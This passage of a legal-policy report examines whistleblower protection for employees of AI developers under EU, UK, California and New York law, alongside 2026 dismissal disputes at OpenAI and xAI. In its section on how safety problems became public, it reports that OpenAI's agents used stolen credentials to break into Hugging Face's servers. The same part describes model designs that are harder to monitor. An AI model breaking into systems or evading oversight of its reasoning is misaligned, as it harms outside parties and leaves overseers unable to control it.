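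That definition is broader than the one applied in the nuclear regulator's case against the Tennessee Valley Authority. The regulator lost because the narrower definition did not cover a manager's complaint about an employee. However, companies can avoid the code's provision more easily, because it lists not retaliating as an example of a good risk culture rather than as a separate promise. The AI Office could treat retaliation as evidence of a poor risk culture, but the code gives employees no right to bring their own claims.

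### One channel for a group, or one for each company

Large AI developers are usually groups of companies, with a parent in one country and subsidiaries that employ staff in other countries. The directive requires an internal channel in every private legal entity with 50 or more workers. Many groups already had a single hotline at headquarters and asked the Commission whether this was enough to comply.

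In letters of June 2021, Commission officials answered that a corporate group's central hotline was not enough. The group may keep it, but each subsidiary with at least 50 workers must also have its own channel. Subsidiaries with 50 to 249 workers may use the parent's investigators if the worker who reports knows this and can insist on a local investigation. Larger subsidiaries must investigate for themselves. If a report reveals a problem that the subsidiary can't solve alone, it may pass the report to the parent if the worker consents.

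Germany disagreed. Its law of 2023 lets an employer hand the running of its channel to a "third party", and the government's explanation of the law says that this can be another company in the same group. The subsidiary remains responsible for stopping any violation. A hypothetical German group with a central hotline at its parent company shows the difference:

| Subsidiary | Commission's reading | German law |
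|---|---|---|
| Munich, 300 workers | Own channel and own investigators | May use the parent's channel and investigators |
| Berlin, 120 workers | Own channel, may use the parent's investigators | May use the parent's channel and investigators |
| Hamburg, 30 workers | No channel required | No channel required |

The Commission relies partly on the directive's text, which names legal entities and contains no exception for groups. If any group could share everything, the special permission for companies with 50 to 249 workers would be largely pointless. Officials also argued that workers are more likely to trust someone close to them. A researcher in Munich can meet in person with a local officer who speaks German and knows who reports to whom. She may suspect that people at headquarters, perhaps nine time zones away, care more about the launch than about her.

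Business groups reply that closeness can be a disadvantage. In an office of 60 people, the officer who receives a report may have lunch with the manager it accuses. A central team handles more cases, can afford specialists and applies the same standard everywhere. It can also notice patterns that no single office would see, such as reports from three subsidiaries that the same executive told staff to skip a test.

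At an AI developer, the need for expertise is a strong argument for investigating reports centrally, since the engineers who can judge a dangerous test result may all work at headquarters. It is a weaker argument for receiving reports centrally, because that requires discretion more than technical knowledge. A sensible arrangement would let the worker choose between a local officer and the central team, and let the local officer consult central experts without naming her. The Commission's reading allows something close to this, but large subsidiaries must still run their own investigations, even when they lack the knowledge to do so. SB 53, by comparison, requires each large developer to have an internal process, regardless of which subsidiary employs the worker.

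The Commission's letters do not bind courts. In March 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ordered Germany to pay €34 million for adopting its whistleblower law late, but no known ruling settles the dispute over corporate groups. Until one does, a developer with offices in several member states may need a different arrangement in each.

### What a worker in Britain has to show

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and several American developers have offices there. Britain left the EU before the directive's deadline and never adopted it. British workers rely on the Employment Rights Act 1996, which Parliament amended in 1998 to protect whistleblowers.

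A worker must reasonably believe that her disclosure is in the public interest and shows a listed type of wrongdoing, as HCR Law's *Whistleblowing Reform* (2026) explains. Stephenson Harwood's *The UK Government's New Consultation On Whistleblowing* (2026) gives the list: a criminal offence, breach of a legal obligation, a miscarriage of justice, danger to someone's health or safety, damage to the environment, sexual harassment, and deliberate concealment of any of these.

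The health and safety category covers danger to people other than colleagues and does not require a broken law, so the pathogen researcher would have a better claim in London than she had in San Francisco in 2023. If the danger lies in the future, however, she must reasonably believe that it is likely to arise. In *Kraus v Penna* (2003), an appeal tribunal held that a "likely" breach of a legal obligation was one that would more probably happen than not. The company could argue that the same test applies to her warning, and that a 2 per cent chance of a catastrophe does not meet it. She could answer that people are in danger as soon as the model is available, even if an attack is improbable. No known ruling has settled this question for AI.

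Other lawful dangers fit the list less well. A model might help a foreign intelligence service read government messages, but the researcher might be unable to show that this endangered anyone's health. She would then look for a legal obligation that the company had broken, but Britain has few that concern frontier models. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, states that the country has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety.

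Protection also depends on who receives the disclosure. A worker can go to her employer or to a "prescribed person", usually a regulator. If she goes to a prescribed person, she must also reasonably believe that her information is "substantially true". There are more than 90 prescribed persons, and none is known to be responsible for frontier AI in general. The act protects disclosures to the press only in limited circumstances, as Doyle Clayton's *Employment Law Guide 2026* notes.

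The British test for dismissal is harder to meet than the American one. The worker's report must be the only or principal reason for the dismissal, according to Legal 500's *What The Government's Consultation On Whistleblowing Reform Could Mean For Employers* (2026). A researcher whose report was one of three equal reasons could therefore win under the American contributing-factor test but lose in Britain. For harm short of dismissal, such as a demotion, the report need only have had a material influence on the employer's decision. If a worker wins a dismissal claim, her compensation is not subject to the ordinary cap.

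About 4 per cent of whistleblowing claims succeed at tribunal, and legal costs can reach hundreds of thousands of pounds, according to *Whistleblowing Effectiveness Review*, Paterson's note on an independent review that the government published in July 2025. Many claims settle or end before a hearing, so the other 96 per cent did not necessarily lack merit.

### The consultation of October 2026

On October 12, 2026, the British government opened a public consultation on whether this law still works. The consultation closes on January 8, 2027, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Whistleblowing* (2026). According to Withers' *The UK Government Consults On Potential Changes To Whistleblowing Law* (2026), the government names frontier AI as a possible source of new risks to public safety, national security and critical infrastructure, and asks whether the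 list of wrongdoing covers them. It has not proposed a new category. Adding one for serious risks to public safety or national security, without requiring the harm to be likely, would close most of the gap in protection for employees who report dangers that break no law.

The consultation also asks who should have protection. The present law may not cover freelancers who run their own businesses, and it does not cover job applicants outside the health service. Protect, a whistleblowing charity, intervened in *Sullivan v Isle of Wight Council* to argue that applicants should be covered, but the Court of Appeal left the question to Parliament. The government thinks that some self-employed people may have a stronger case than volunteers. It would consider how likely they are to encounter wrongdoing, how important their disclosures are, how vulnerable they are to retaliation and whether they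 have other ways to report. A freelance red-teamer has a strong case under these criteria because the company pays her to find dangers and can stop hiring her without giving a reason.

Two smaller changes would help people who act quickly. The government may drop the "substantially true" requirement for reports to regulators. It may also extend the deadline for seeking interim relief from 7 to 14 days, which is still little time for someone who has just lost her job to find a lawyer. Under interim relief, a tribunal can order an employer to keep paying a dismissed employee until her case ends.

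British employers generally have no legal duty to maintain a whistleblowing policy or investigate a report. The government may just improve its guidance, or it may require all public employers, and private ones with at least 50 employees, to have procedures or face civil penalties. Under such a requirement, employers would not have to investigate every report formally, but would have to take reasonable steps to assess whether it had merit, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Government Launches Consultation On Whistleblowing Regime* (2026) explains. The procedures could follow Ireland's version of the EU directive, with fixed deadlines and an impartial person in charge, or the looser rules for British banks. If Britain chose the Irish version, it would also have to decide whether a corporate group can share one reporting channel.

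In *Whistleblowing Reform* (2026), Slaughter and May expects a limited practical effect because most large and medium-sized businesses already have whistleblowing policies. AI developers probably have them too, but at present no regulator can penalise most of these developers for failing to put their policies into practice.

The proposed financial rewards would do little for AI safety. The Serious Fraud Office, which prosecutes complex fraud and bribery, would pay people whose information leads to a company's conviction or to a deferred prosecution agreement, in which the company accepts penalties to avoid trial. An employee might qualify by proving that her company had lied to investors about its safety tests, but reporting a dangerous model would not be enough unless an economic crime was involved.

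The day after the consultation opened, former OpenAI and Anthropic employees told a parliamentary committee about the safety concerns that led them to leave (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). Former employees also described contracts and financial pressures that discourage staff from speaking, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. British law already voids any contract term that prevents a protected disclosure, but it does not stop a company from making shares conditional on a general promise not to criticise the company.

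In its November report, the committee listed insufficient protection for whistleblowers among ten gaps in Britain's AI safeguards. It called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator with power to pause dangerous training. Such a regulator could also become the prescribed person that AI employees now lack. The government is expected to respond to the whistleblowing consultation in 2027, according to Littler Mendelson's *UK Government Launches Consultation On Whistleblowing Reform* (2026). Until Parliament acts, British AI employees must rely on the existing list of prescribed persons.

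## 2026: dismissals, safety incidents, state action and company policies

Three disputes over dismissals at AI developers became public in 2026. In each, the worker had raised safety concerns, and no court is known to have ruled on whether those concerns led to the dismissal.

### The OpenAI executive who opposed "adult mode"

In October 2025 Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would write erotica for verified adults, a feature the press called "adult mode". Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, opposed it. A council that advised OpenAI on well-being also asked the company to reconsider the release, according to Thubron (2026) in *OpenAI executive who opposed ChatGPT "adult mode" fired over sex discrimination claim*. Sayidali and colleagues add that Beiermeister had raised concerns about child safety.

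OpenAI dismissed her in early January 2026, after a leave of absence. According to The Currency's *OpenAI executive who opposed adult mode fired for sexual discrimination*, the company told her the reason was sexual discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false". OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her views on adult mode or any other issue she might have raised. Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"* calls the dismissal "shady", but the public evidence does not establish which side is right.

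Her strongest public evidence is that OpenAI dismissed her within weeks of her objections. Courts often treat such timing as some evidence of a link between the objections and the dismissal. It is weaker evidence for someone whose job is to object, because a policy executive who raises a concern every month will have raised one shortly before any dismissal, whatever the reason for it.

The company's stated reason is also hard for outsiders to test. An employer has to take a discrimination complaint seriously, even if the person accused has recently criticised a product. If Beiermeister met her burden under the contributing-factor test, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have dismissed her over the discrimination complaint alone.

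The result would depend on records that only the company holds. OpenAI would have a good defence if the colleague complained before adult mode was announced and an investigator with no stake in the launch upheld the complaint. Her case would be much stronger if the complaint surfaced only after her objections, the investigator reported to the executive in charge of the launch, and other managers had received only a warning for similar conduct. None of these details is public, and the colleague's privacy gives OpenAI a legitimate reason not to publish them.

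Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody in her position could prove retaliation, and that this sends a message to everyone still at the company. The second point holds even if OpenAI was right to dismiss her, because her former colleagues can't see the evidence either, and a justified dismissal may silence them just as much as a retaliatory one.

### Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI

Devin Kim, an engineer, sued xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in a California state court on June 9, 2026. Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), written by his lawyers, gives only his version of events. Neither xAI nor its parent company SpaceX had commented when Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?* reported the case.

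Kim joined xAI in April 2024, when it had about 30 employees. That December he was promoted to lead its research tools, reporting to Jimmy Ba, one of xAI's founders. Kim says he complained that month that xAI devoted too few resources to safety. In January 2025 he warned that its chatbot, Grok, could give people usable guidance on making bombs or biological weapons. In July he proposed stricter tests for biological risks and training Grok to refuse dangerous questions.

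According to the complaint, Ba replied to such warnings that "AI safety is useless" and once said that "AI will kill us all anyway". Kim also studied whether Grok treated racial groups differently, and says he told Ba it was biased. On July 8, 2025, Grok praised Hitler in public posts and called itself "MechaHitler". The company blamed faulty code, while Kim blames clumsy instructions meant to correct a perceived political bias.

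Ba dismissed Kim on September 15, in the same week that Kim planned to present his findings to the company's leaders. Kim says that Ba made several false accusations at the dismissal meeting and then withdrew them. If he can prove this, it would be better evidence of retaliation than timing alone, because an employer that keeps changing its reasons may be hiding the real one.

xAI has an obvious reply even on Kim's own account. He had complained for nine months, and the company had kept him on. Kim could answer that his earlier complaints mostly stayed with Ba and a few colleagues, whereas the presentation would have reached people above Ba. He says that Musk wanted proper safety testing and that Ba ignored Musk's instructions. A supervisor who is disobeying his own superior has a particular motive for stopping such a presentation.

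Kim seeks compensatory and punitive damages and a declaration that xAI and SpaceX broke California's whistleblower laws. SpaceX is a defendant because it acquired xAI in February 2026 and, according to the complaint, took on xAI's liabilities. Ba left xAI the same month.

### How long it can take to get into court

Kim filed his case in open court and asked for a jury. Another retaliation case against SpaceX shows how long a dispute over where a case should be heard can delay the rest of it. In 2022 the company dismissed eight engineers who had helped write an open letter criticising sexual remarks Musk had made online. They sued in 2024, and SpaceX tried to move the case into arbitration, as their contracts required.

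On November 10, 2026, a federal appeals court ruled two to one that the engineers fired by SpaceX could keep their case in open court, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Engineers Fired After Calling Out Elon Musk's Sexual Remarks*. The court relied on a 2022 law that lets workers avoid arbitration in sexual harassment disputes. More than four years after the dismissals, no court had considered whether SpaceX retaliated.

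That exception would not help a researcher whose dispute concerns only a model's safety. Unless Congress passes the pending federal bill, an arbitration clause in her contract may still require her to argue her case in private.

### The three researchers who worked with outside experts

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, the non-profit that investigated how OpenAI's agents came to hack Hugging Face in July.

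Korbak wrote on October 8 that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and a guard then took his badge and walked him out. He says someone told him orally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was that he had warned for several months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Developers do this monitoring by reading the reasoning an agent writes down as it works, which is one of the best ways to catch it misbehaving.

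Balesni says OpenAI told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denies. In a joint letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees, the three said they had dealt with outsiders in coordination with board members and senior executives. They denied being the source of a press report about new OpenAI model designs that are harder to monitor. The letter also says Wang accidentally opened a sensitive email and told an executive, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

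OpenAI replied the next day that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports. It said the breach of trust went beyond what the letter described, but gave no details. In the same statement, OpenAI denied that the firings were about safety concerns and said it had never dismissed anyone for raising them, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*.

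These accounts are partly compatible. OpenAI may have evidence that it never showed the researchers, who may have sincerely believed that their contacts were authorised. If the case reached a court, the lack of written reasons would make it easier to argue that OpenAI settled on an explanation after the dismissals. The company could counter with investigation records that predate them.

Wang wrote that they were not the first people OpenAI had pushed out "under suspicious circumstances". Leopold Aschenbrenner had said something similar about his own dismissal in 2024, which also involved an alleged leak. Two disputed cases are too few to prove a pattern, but they show why outsiders have difficulty assessing an accusation of leaking. The company can't describe the material without revealing it, and the worker can't publish it to prove that it was harmless.

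### Whether the law covered what they reported

A worker who proves she lost her job because of her report can still lose her case if the report was not a protected disclosure. No court has applied these laws to the three disputes, so the table gives the likely legal position, assuming each worker described the concern accurately.

| Concern | SB 53's rule for covered employees | California section 1102.5 | Federal bill S. 1792, if passed |
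|---|---|---|---|
| Child safety in adult mode (Beiermeister) | Not covered | Covered if she reasonably suspected a breach of law | Covered if the danger was substantial and specific |
| Help with bombs or biological weapons (Kim) | Not yet in force when xAI dismissed him | Covered if he reasonably suspected a breach of law | Probably covered |
| Racial and political bias in Grok (Kim) | Not covered | Covered if he reasonably suspected a breach of law | Covered if it broke federal law |
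| Losing the ability to monitor agents (Korbak) | Possibly covered, as a risk of losing control | Covered if he reasonably suspected a breach of law, including SB 53 | Possibly covered |

Kim's case shows how much work it can take to connect a safety concern to a law. He relies partly on section 1102.5, so his lawyers have to identify laws that he reasonably believed xAI was breaking. They cite consumer protection, internet regulation and weapons law, among others. On weapons, they say Grok would be giving instructions to users who the company knew, or had reason to know, intended violence. But a safety test usually shows what a model will tell people, not what xAI knew about a particular user. A court might still find his belief reasonable.

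The complaint's most concrete allegation of lawbreaking would help him least under section 1102.5, which covers breaches of American law. The complaint alleges that in August 2025 Ba misdescribed a coding model to avoid tests that European rules required, until Musk intervened. A warning about European rules would not qualify by itself.

If xAI had dismissed Kim a few months later, SB 53 might have protected his warnings about biological weapons even if xAI had broken no law. He would still have had to show that he was a covered employee. He led research tools and studied safety alongside that work, so the company could have argued that assessing catastrophic risk was not his responsibility.

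Korbak and Balesni would face a different problem. None of these laws lists an outside evaluator such as METR as a recipient of protected disclosures, so a warning that may be protected when made to a manager is not protected when made to METR. If OpenAI proved that it dismissed Korbak only for what he told METR, it might win under both Californian laws, even though it had brought METR in to investigate. Korbak would need to show that his internal warnings also contributed to his dismissal.

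This gap affects the kind of oversight AI developers say they want. An outside evaluator gets much of its information from the company's staff. If the company can fire staff for a conversation it later considers too frank, they will say less, and the evaluator may not notice what is missing.

### How safety problems became public

The attack on Hugging Face became public without a whistleblower. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, 2026, and OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers four days later. According to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the agents had used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers, looking for information they needed for a task.

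| Problem | Who first made it public |
|---|---|
| Grok's praise of Hitler, July 2025 | Users of the social network X, who saw the posts |
| Alleged attempt to avoid European tests, August 2025 | A former employee, in a lawsuit ten months later |
| Attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | The victim, followed by the company responsible |
| OpenAI's designs for models that are harder to monitor | The press, apparently through a leak |

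Victims and users noticed the two problems that reached them. The other two, one of which is still an unproven allegation, stayed inside the company until someone with inside knowledge spoke. Four examples can't establish a rule, but the difference makes sense. A company whose servers have been attacked has good reason to investigate, while outsiders can't see when a developer has skipped a test or chosen a design that hides a model's reasoning.

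Even in the Hugging Face case, the victim saw only part of what had happened. METR's August report revealed much more to the public, including that about 700 agents had joined the attack. METR could report this because OpenAI let it investigate and assigned staff to answer its questions. A company that refused to cooperate could have kept the scale of the attack secret for longer, unless an employee disclosed it or a court or regulator demanded the records.

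This evidence does not show how many incidents remain hidden, because a list of known incidents omits any that a company has concealed. It also does not show that a whistleblower would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. No employee is known to have warned about it beforehand, and a warning helps only if the person who receives it can act in time.

Kim says he warned Ba about Grok's bias, and that Ba rejected advice to add safeguards before the release of Grok 4 in July 2025. Protection from retaliation would have kept Kim in his job, but it would not have required xAI to change the model.

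### New York's appeal to AI workers

On September 17, 2026, New York Attorney General Letitia James asked workers who knew of dangerous or potentially illegal conduct at AI companies to report it to her office (Gurrieri, 2026, *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity*). They can use a secure, confidential online portal. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, reports will probably come from current and former employees, contractors and others with inside knowledge.

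James can already act on some of these reports. New York's SHIELD Act requires companies to take reasonable care of residents' personal data, so an engineer could report that her employer leaves users' conversations unprotected. James's office has also indicated that it will seek civil remedies under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law, so a worker could report that her company's agents had entered someone else's system.

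From January 1, 2027, James can also enforce the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which requires large developers to publish their safety measures and report safety incidents promptly. The act lets members of the public as well as developers report a critical safety incident to a state office. A report must include the incident's date, a short description, the reason it qualifies and whether it arose from the company's internal use of a model, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Employees are also members of the public, and they are more likely than anyone else outside management to know about an incident inside a laboratory.

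A reporting channel doesn't protect the employees who use it from retaliation. Early versions of the RAISE bill included a ban on retaliation but never used the word "whistleblower", as Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* points out. The enacted law is not known to have kept that ban, and individuals have no right to sue under it, so a New York employee would rely on section 740 of the state's Labor Law.

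Using the portal without first telling a supervisor can weaken an employee's claim under section 740. If an engineer in New York sends evidence through it without telling anyone at work, and her employer then identifies her as the source and dismisses her, she would have to rely on one of the section's exceptions, such as imminent danger. Emailing her supervisor first would strengthen her legal claim, but it would also identify her as the likely source.

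Legislators could remove this conflict by letting workers report to the Attorney General's portal without telling a supervisor first. Until they do, a worker who has time should ask a lawyer which risk is greater in her case.

A colleague in San Francisco could also use the portal, but her protection would depend on what she reported. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects reports to a government agency and does not say that the agency must be Californian, so a report of lawbreaking would probably be protected. But the Attorney General referred to in SB 53 is almost certainly California's, so warning James about a catastrophic risk that breaks no law would probably not be a protected disclosure.

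The office will need staff who can understand the reports it receives through the portal. On November 17, 2026, James announced a new AI safety and enforcement unit that will enforce the RAISE Act and lend technical expertise to the office's other investigations, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) reports that the unit was still hiring lawyers later that month. No known figures show how many people have used the portal or what the office has done with their reports.

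Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, SB 315. Crowell & Moring consider the three states' laws a de facto national standard for reporting safety incidents. The states have not agreed on a standard for protecting the employees who know about those incidents. *Stopping AI Harm Starts With Protecting Whistleblowers*, published by Tech Policy Press, reports that all three states had bills in 2025 that would have protected AI whistleblowers. California's SB 53 is the only one known to have become law with such protection.

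Since January 2025, the Illinois Whistleblower Act, a general law, has protected workers who in good faith report a breach of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. In this respect, Illinois employees are better protected than most employees in California.

### Secrecy rules inside the companies

The October dispute at OpenAI was about the company's rules on sensitive information rather than its whistleblowing policy. OpenAI gave an assurance in 2024 that the whistleblowing policy covered protected disclosures, but this does little to protect a researcher who discusses a safety problem with an outside expert.

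OpenAI says the researchers broke clear policies, while the researchers say they acted "within the working norms of the time". Both statements could be true if managers routinely allowed conversations that the written rules prohibited. Employees are at risk when managers tolerate widespread rule-breaking, because the company can later enforce the rule against only the person it wants to remove. Injured railway workers at BNSF faced a similar risk.

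A company can reduce this risk by writing down in advance which employees may talk to an evaluator and what they may share. Employees also need someone who can settle doubtful cases quickly, since safety investigations often can't wait for a committee. OpenAI said in October that it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors and would announce the details within weeks. Those contracts could set out what staff may tell the assessors and bar the company from punishing them for answering honestly. An employee might not be able to enforce a contract she did not sign, but an assessor could make the clause a condition of its work and report any breach.

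Before the October dismissals, OpenAI could also have asked whether colleagues might see them as retaliation, as a 2009 order required the Tennessee Valley Authority to do. It would surely have concluded that they might, since it was dismissing METR's main technical contact only weeks after METR published its report. It could still have dismissed the three researchers, but given them written reasons and had someone outside their chain of command review the decision. Managers at the Watts Bar plant let such reviews lapse, which suggests an outside reviewer would be more reliable than an internal one.

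Kim says that at xAI he took his concerns to his supervisor, the company's safety adviser and the head of a research team. He says the supervisor, who had the power to dismiss him, was also the person most opposed to those concerns. SB 53 now requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel, which would let employees bypass such a supervisor. But if an engineer is well known for raising a particular risk, colleagues would probably guess who had written the report.

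Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's statement that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. A company could make such a claim easier to check by publishing how many reports it received each year, how many it upheld, and how many of the people who made them left within a year. High turnover among those people would give directors and regulators a reason to look at individual cases, though it would not prove retaliation, since people who distrust a company's safety work often leave by choice.

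## 2026: how far a remedy should reach inside an AI developer

If a court finds that an AI developer dismissed a researcher at one office for reporting a dangerous model, it can reinstate her. It then has to decide whether to order anything at the company's other offices, where nobody has proved retaliation but staff answer to the same executives and signed the same contracts.

No known decision by a court or regulator settles how far a remedy should reach inside an AI developer. SB 53 and the pending federal bill, S. 1792, both allow non-monetary orders, but neither specifies which workplaces an order may cover. For now, lawyers have to infer an answer from those two texts, the general law of injunctions, and the older rulings on labour, nuclear and freight companies.

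### How the violation limits the order

In *Califano v. Yamasaki* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court stated the general rule that the reach of an injunction is "dictated by the extent of the violation established", not by how widely the plaintiffs are spread. The government had been recovering overpaid Social Security benefits by cutting people's later payments without first giving them an oral hearing, and some recipients sued on behalf of everyone in the country in the same position. The Court was answering the government's objection that nationwide relief would burden it more than the plaintiffs' own needs justified.

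An employee who proves that headquarters adopted an unlawful policy for every office has therefore established a violation at every office. Proving only that her manager dismissed her does not establish this, no matter how many colleagues at other offices support her. *Califano* does not establish how a court should describe the violation, and the parties will usually disagree about whether it was one dismissal or, as the employee will argue, a practice that led to her dismissal.

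*Trump v. CASA* is less helpful to an employee who sues alone. Federal judges had blocked President Trump's order restricting birthright citizenship, and their injunctions covered everyone, not just the people who sued. The U.S. Supreme Court (2025) held that the Judiciary Act of 1789, the source of federal courts' general power to issue injunctions, does not let them issue injunctions that broad. A court may give the plaintiffs complete relief, but other people may benefit only incidentally.

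The Court's example is a woman who plays loud music all night. If one neighbour sues and the judge orders her to turn it down, the other neighbours can sleep too. But only the neighbour who sued can enforce the order, so if the music starts again, anyone else who wants to stop it has to bring a new case. Complete relief is the most a judge may order, and the judge may order less.

*CASA* does not settle how far a remedy for AI employees should reach. It concerned orders against the government, and the Judiciary Act does not govern a California court hearing a claim under SB 53 or an agency such as the Labor Department. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. CASA, Inc. and Nationwide Injunctions During the Second Trump Administration* notes that the decision left litigants several possible ways to seek wider relief.

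One of these is a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of many. The group must be too large for everyone to join the case, its members must share questions of law or fact, and the people who sue must have claims typical of the group and represent the others adequately. Hundreds of employees who signed the same secrecy agreement could meet these conditions, but five employees each dismissed by a different manager over a different report probably could not.

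The Court in *Califano* also found the classes too broad because they included people who had never filed the request that the statute required. S. 1792, the federal bill, requires a complaint to the Labor Department before a lawsuit, so a developer could argue that a class must exclude every colleague who never filed one.

### What Epic won from Apple

One plaintiff can obtain an order against a private company that also protects others, as Epic Games did against Apple. Epic, which makes games and runs an online store for them, challenged Apple's rules barring app developers from directing customers to buy outside Apple's store. Epic sued alone, but the injunction covered all developers. After *CASA*, Apple argued that the order should protect only Epic and its subsidiaries, or at most games that link to Epic's store.

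In December 2025, Apple lost its argument that the injunction Epic won should cover only Epic. The Ninth Circuit reasoned in *Epic Games, Inc. v. Apple Inc* (2025) that Epic's store can also win customers from other developers' apps, so an order limited to Epic would not have repaired Epic's loss. The court softened some of the duties in a later order that enforced the injunction, for example by letting Apple stop developers from making their links more prominent than Apple's, but it still applied those duties to Apple's treatment of all developers. A judge can therefore ease an order's requirements while leaving its coverage unchanged.

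An AI employee could use the same reasoning if her own protection depends on how the company treats her colleagues. For example, if the company had to keep only her reports anonymous, anyone who saw an anonymous report would know it was hers. An anonymous reporting channel can therefore protect her only if it also protects other people, and their benefit is incidental, like the neighbours' quiet night.

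The argument works less well for a contract. A court can give one employee complete relief by freeing her from an unlawful secrecy clause, even if the same clause stays in everyone else's contract. The labour board could order Guardsmark to correct its handbook at every office because the board enforces the rights of employees generally. An employee suing for herself in federal court will find it harder to get an order that broad, even when the company plainly used the same document everywhere.

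The Ninth Circuit also relied on its earlier ruling in a case against Google, which read *CASA* as interpreting the Judiciary Act, not the powers that antitrust law gives courts. S. 1792 would likewise give courts a specific power to order remedies, so an employee could argue that *CASA* does not limit that power. Apple (2026) challenged the Ninth Circuit's approach in the Supreme Court, objecting to an injunction that granted relief to "millions of nonparty developers" in a case brought by Epic alone.

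The Supreme Court agreed on June 30, 2026, to hear Apple's appeal, but it will not review the Ninth Circuit's reading of *CASA*. The order in *Apple Inc. v. Epic Games, Inc.* (2026) limits the case to whether a court can punish a company for breaking the "spirit" of an injunction that does not mention the company's conduct. The Ninth Circuit's reading therefore still applies in California and the other western states it covers, though the justices have not endorsed it. If the justices side with Apple, anyone drafting an order meant to change what happens in a New York office will have to mention that office and state exactly what the company must do there.

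### Orders before trial

A court can also protect a whistleblower before it decides her case. The Sixth Circuit (2023), a federal appeals court, upheld an order that Starbucks temporarily reinstate seven workers it had dismissed in Memphis. The labour board had shown reasonable cause to believe that Starbucks broke the law, and the dismissals had a chilling effect on support for the union.

The Supreme Court set that decision aside in *Starbucks v. McKinney*, by a vote of 8–1 according to SCOTUSblog's *Starbucks Corp. v. McKinney*. The labour act lets a court grant temporary relief that it considers "just and proper". According to Mann's *Justices side with Starbucks in union organizing dispute*, Justice Thomas read those words as referring to the traditional test for temporary injunctions. Under that test, the board must show that it is likely to win and that irreparable harm is likely without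 an order. The court also weighs the hardship to each side and the public interest.

SB 53 also uses the words "just and proper", so a developer might argue that the same traditional test applies. That argument is weak in a California court because SB 53 requires the court to issue appropriate relief once the employee shows reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred. Mann reports that the justices found no such instruction in the labour act's clause on temporary relief, although another part of that act does depart from the traditional rules. A company based in another state may sometimes be able to move the case to federal court, where a judge would be more likely to apply the traditional test.

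*McKinney* concerned when a court may issue a temporary order, not how many workplaces the order may cover, but it makes proof of fear more important in federal court. According to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, the Sixth Circuit later held in a case about Trinity Health Grand Haven Hospital that the labour board could not prove irreparable harm just by showing that the employer refused to bargain. A federal judge might be equally reluctant to assume that one dismissal in San Francisco has frightened staff in New York. An employee would need evidence such as a staff survey, testimony from colleagues in New York, or a fall in reports after the news spread.

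### SB 53's clauses on notices, courts and chilling effects

One duty in California's SB 53 already applies across a company. Frontier developers must tell all covered employees about their rights, and can do so in two ways. A developer can display a notice at all times in "any workplace maintained by the frontier developer", give new covered employees an equivalent notice, and periodically send one to those who work remotely. Or it can send every covered employee a written notice at least once a year and make sure that each one receives and acknowledges it.

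A developer that relied on posters and put them up only at its headquarters would break this duty at its other California offices, even if nobody there had faced retaliation. An order to put up the missing posters would cover several sites because the developer broke the duty at several sites. The clause probably does not support a broader remedy. An employee could argue that the Legislature treated a developer as a single employer with many workplaces, and accounted for employees who have no workplace at all. The company would answer that the Legislature wrote "any workplace" in the clause on notices but left it out of the clauses on injunctions.

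The company has the better argument on the text. The employee can cite another section, which requires courts to construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes. That requirement helps when a clause is ambiguous, but the clauses on injunctions don't mention workplaces at all.

The clause on where to seek a temporary injunction does not settle the question either. A covered employee may go to the superior court in any county where the alleged violation happened, or where "the person" resides or transacts business. "The person" is evidently the accused party, because the employee has to serve notice on it. A researcher dismissed in San Francisco could therefore file in Los Angeles if her employer does business there, but the court's order would not necessarily extend to every place where the company does business.

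The duty to consider "the chilling effect on other covered employees" comes closest to addressing how far a remedy should reach, because those employees may work at any of the company's sites. An employee could argue that if fear in another office helps justify an order, the order should address that fear. The company would reply that the court considers this fear only when deciding whether temporary relief is just and proper, and that reinstating the researcher may be enough to reassure her colleagues.

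Which of them is right should depend on what the colleagues know. If the whole company read about the dismissal on its internal chat, announcing the reinstatement only in San Francisco would leave employees elsewhere afraid. Ordering the company to notify everyone who heard about the dismissal would be modest and clearly connected to the harm. Fear alone would be a poor reason to appoint a monitor at an office where nobody has complained about managers.

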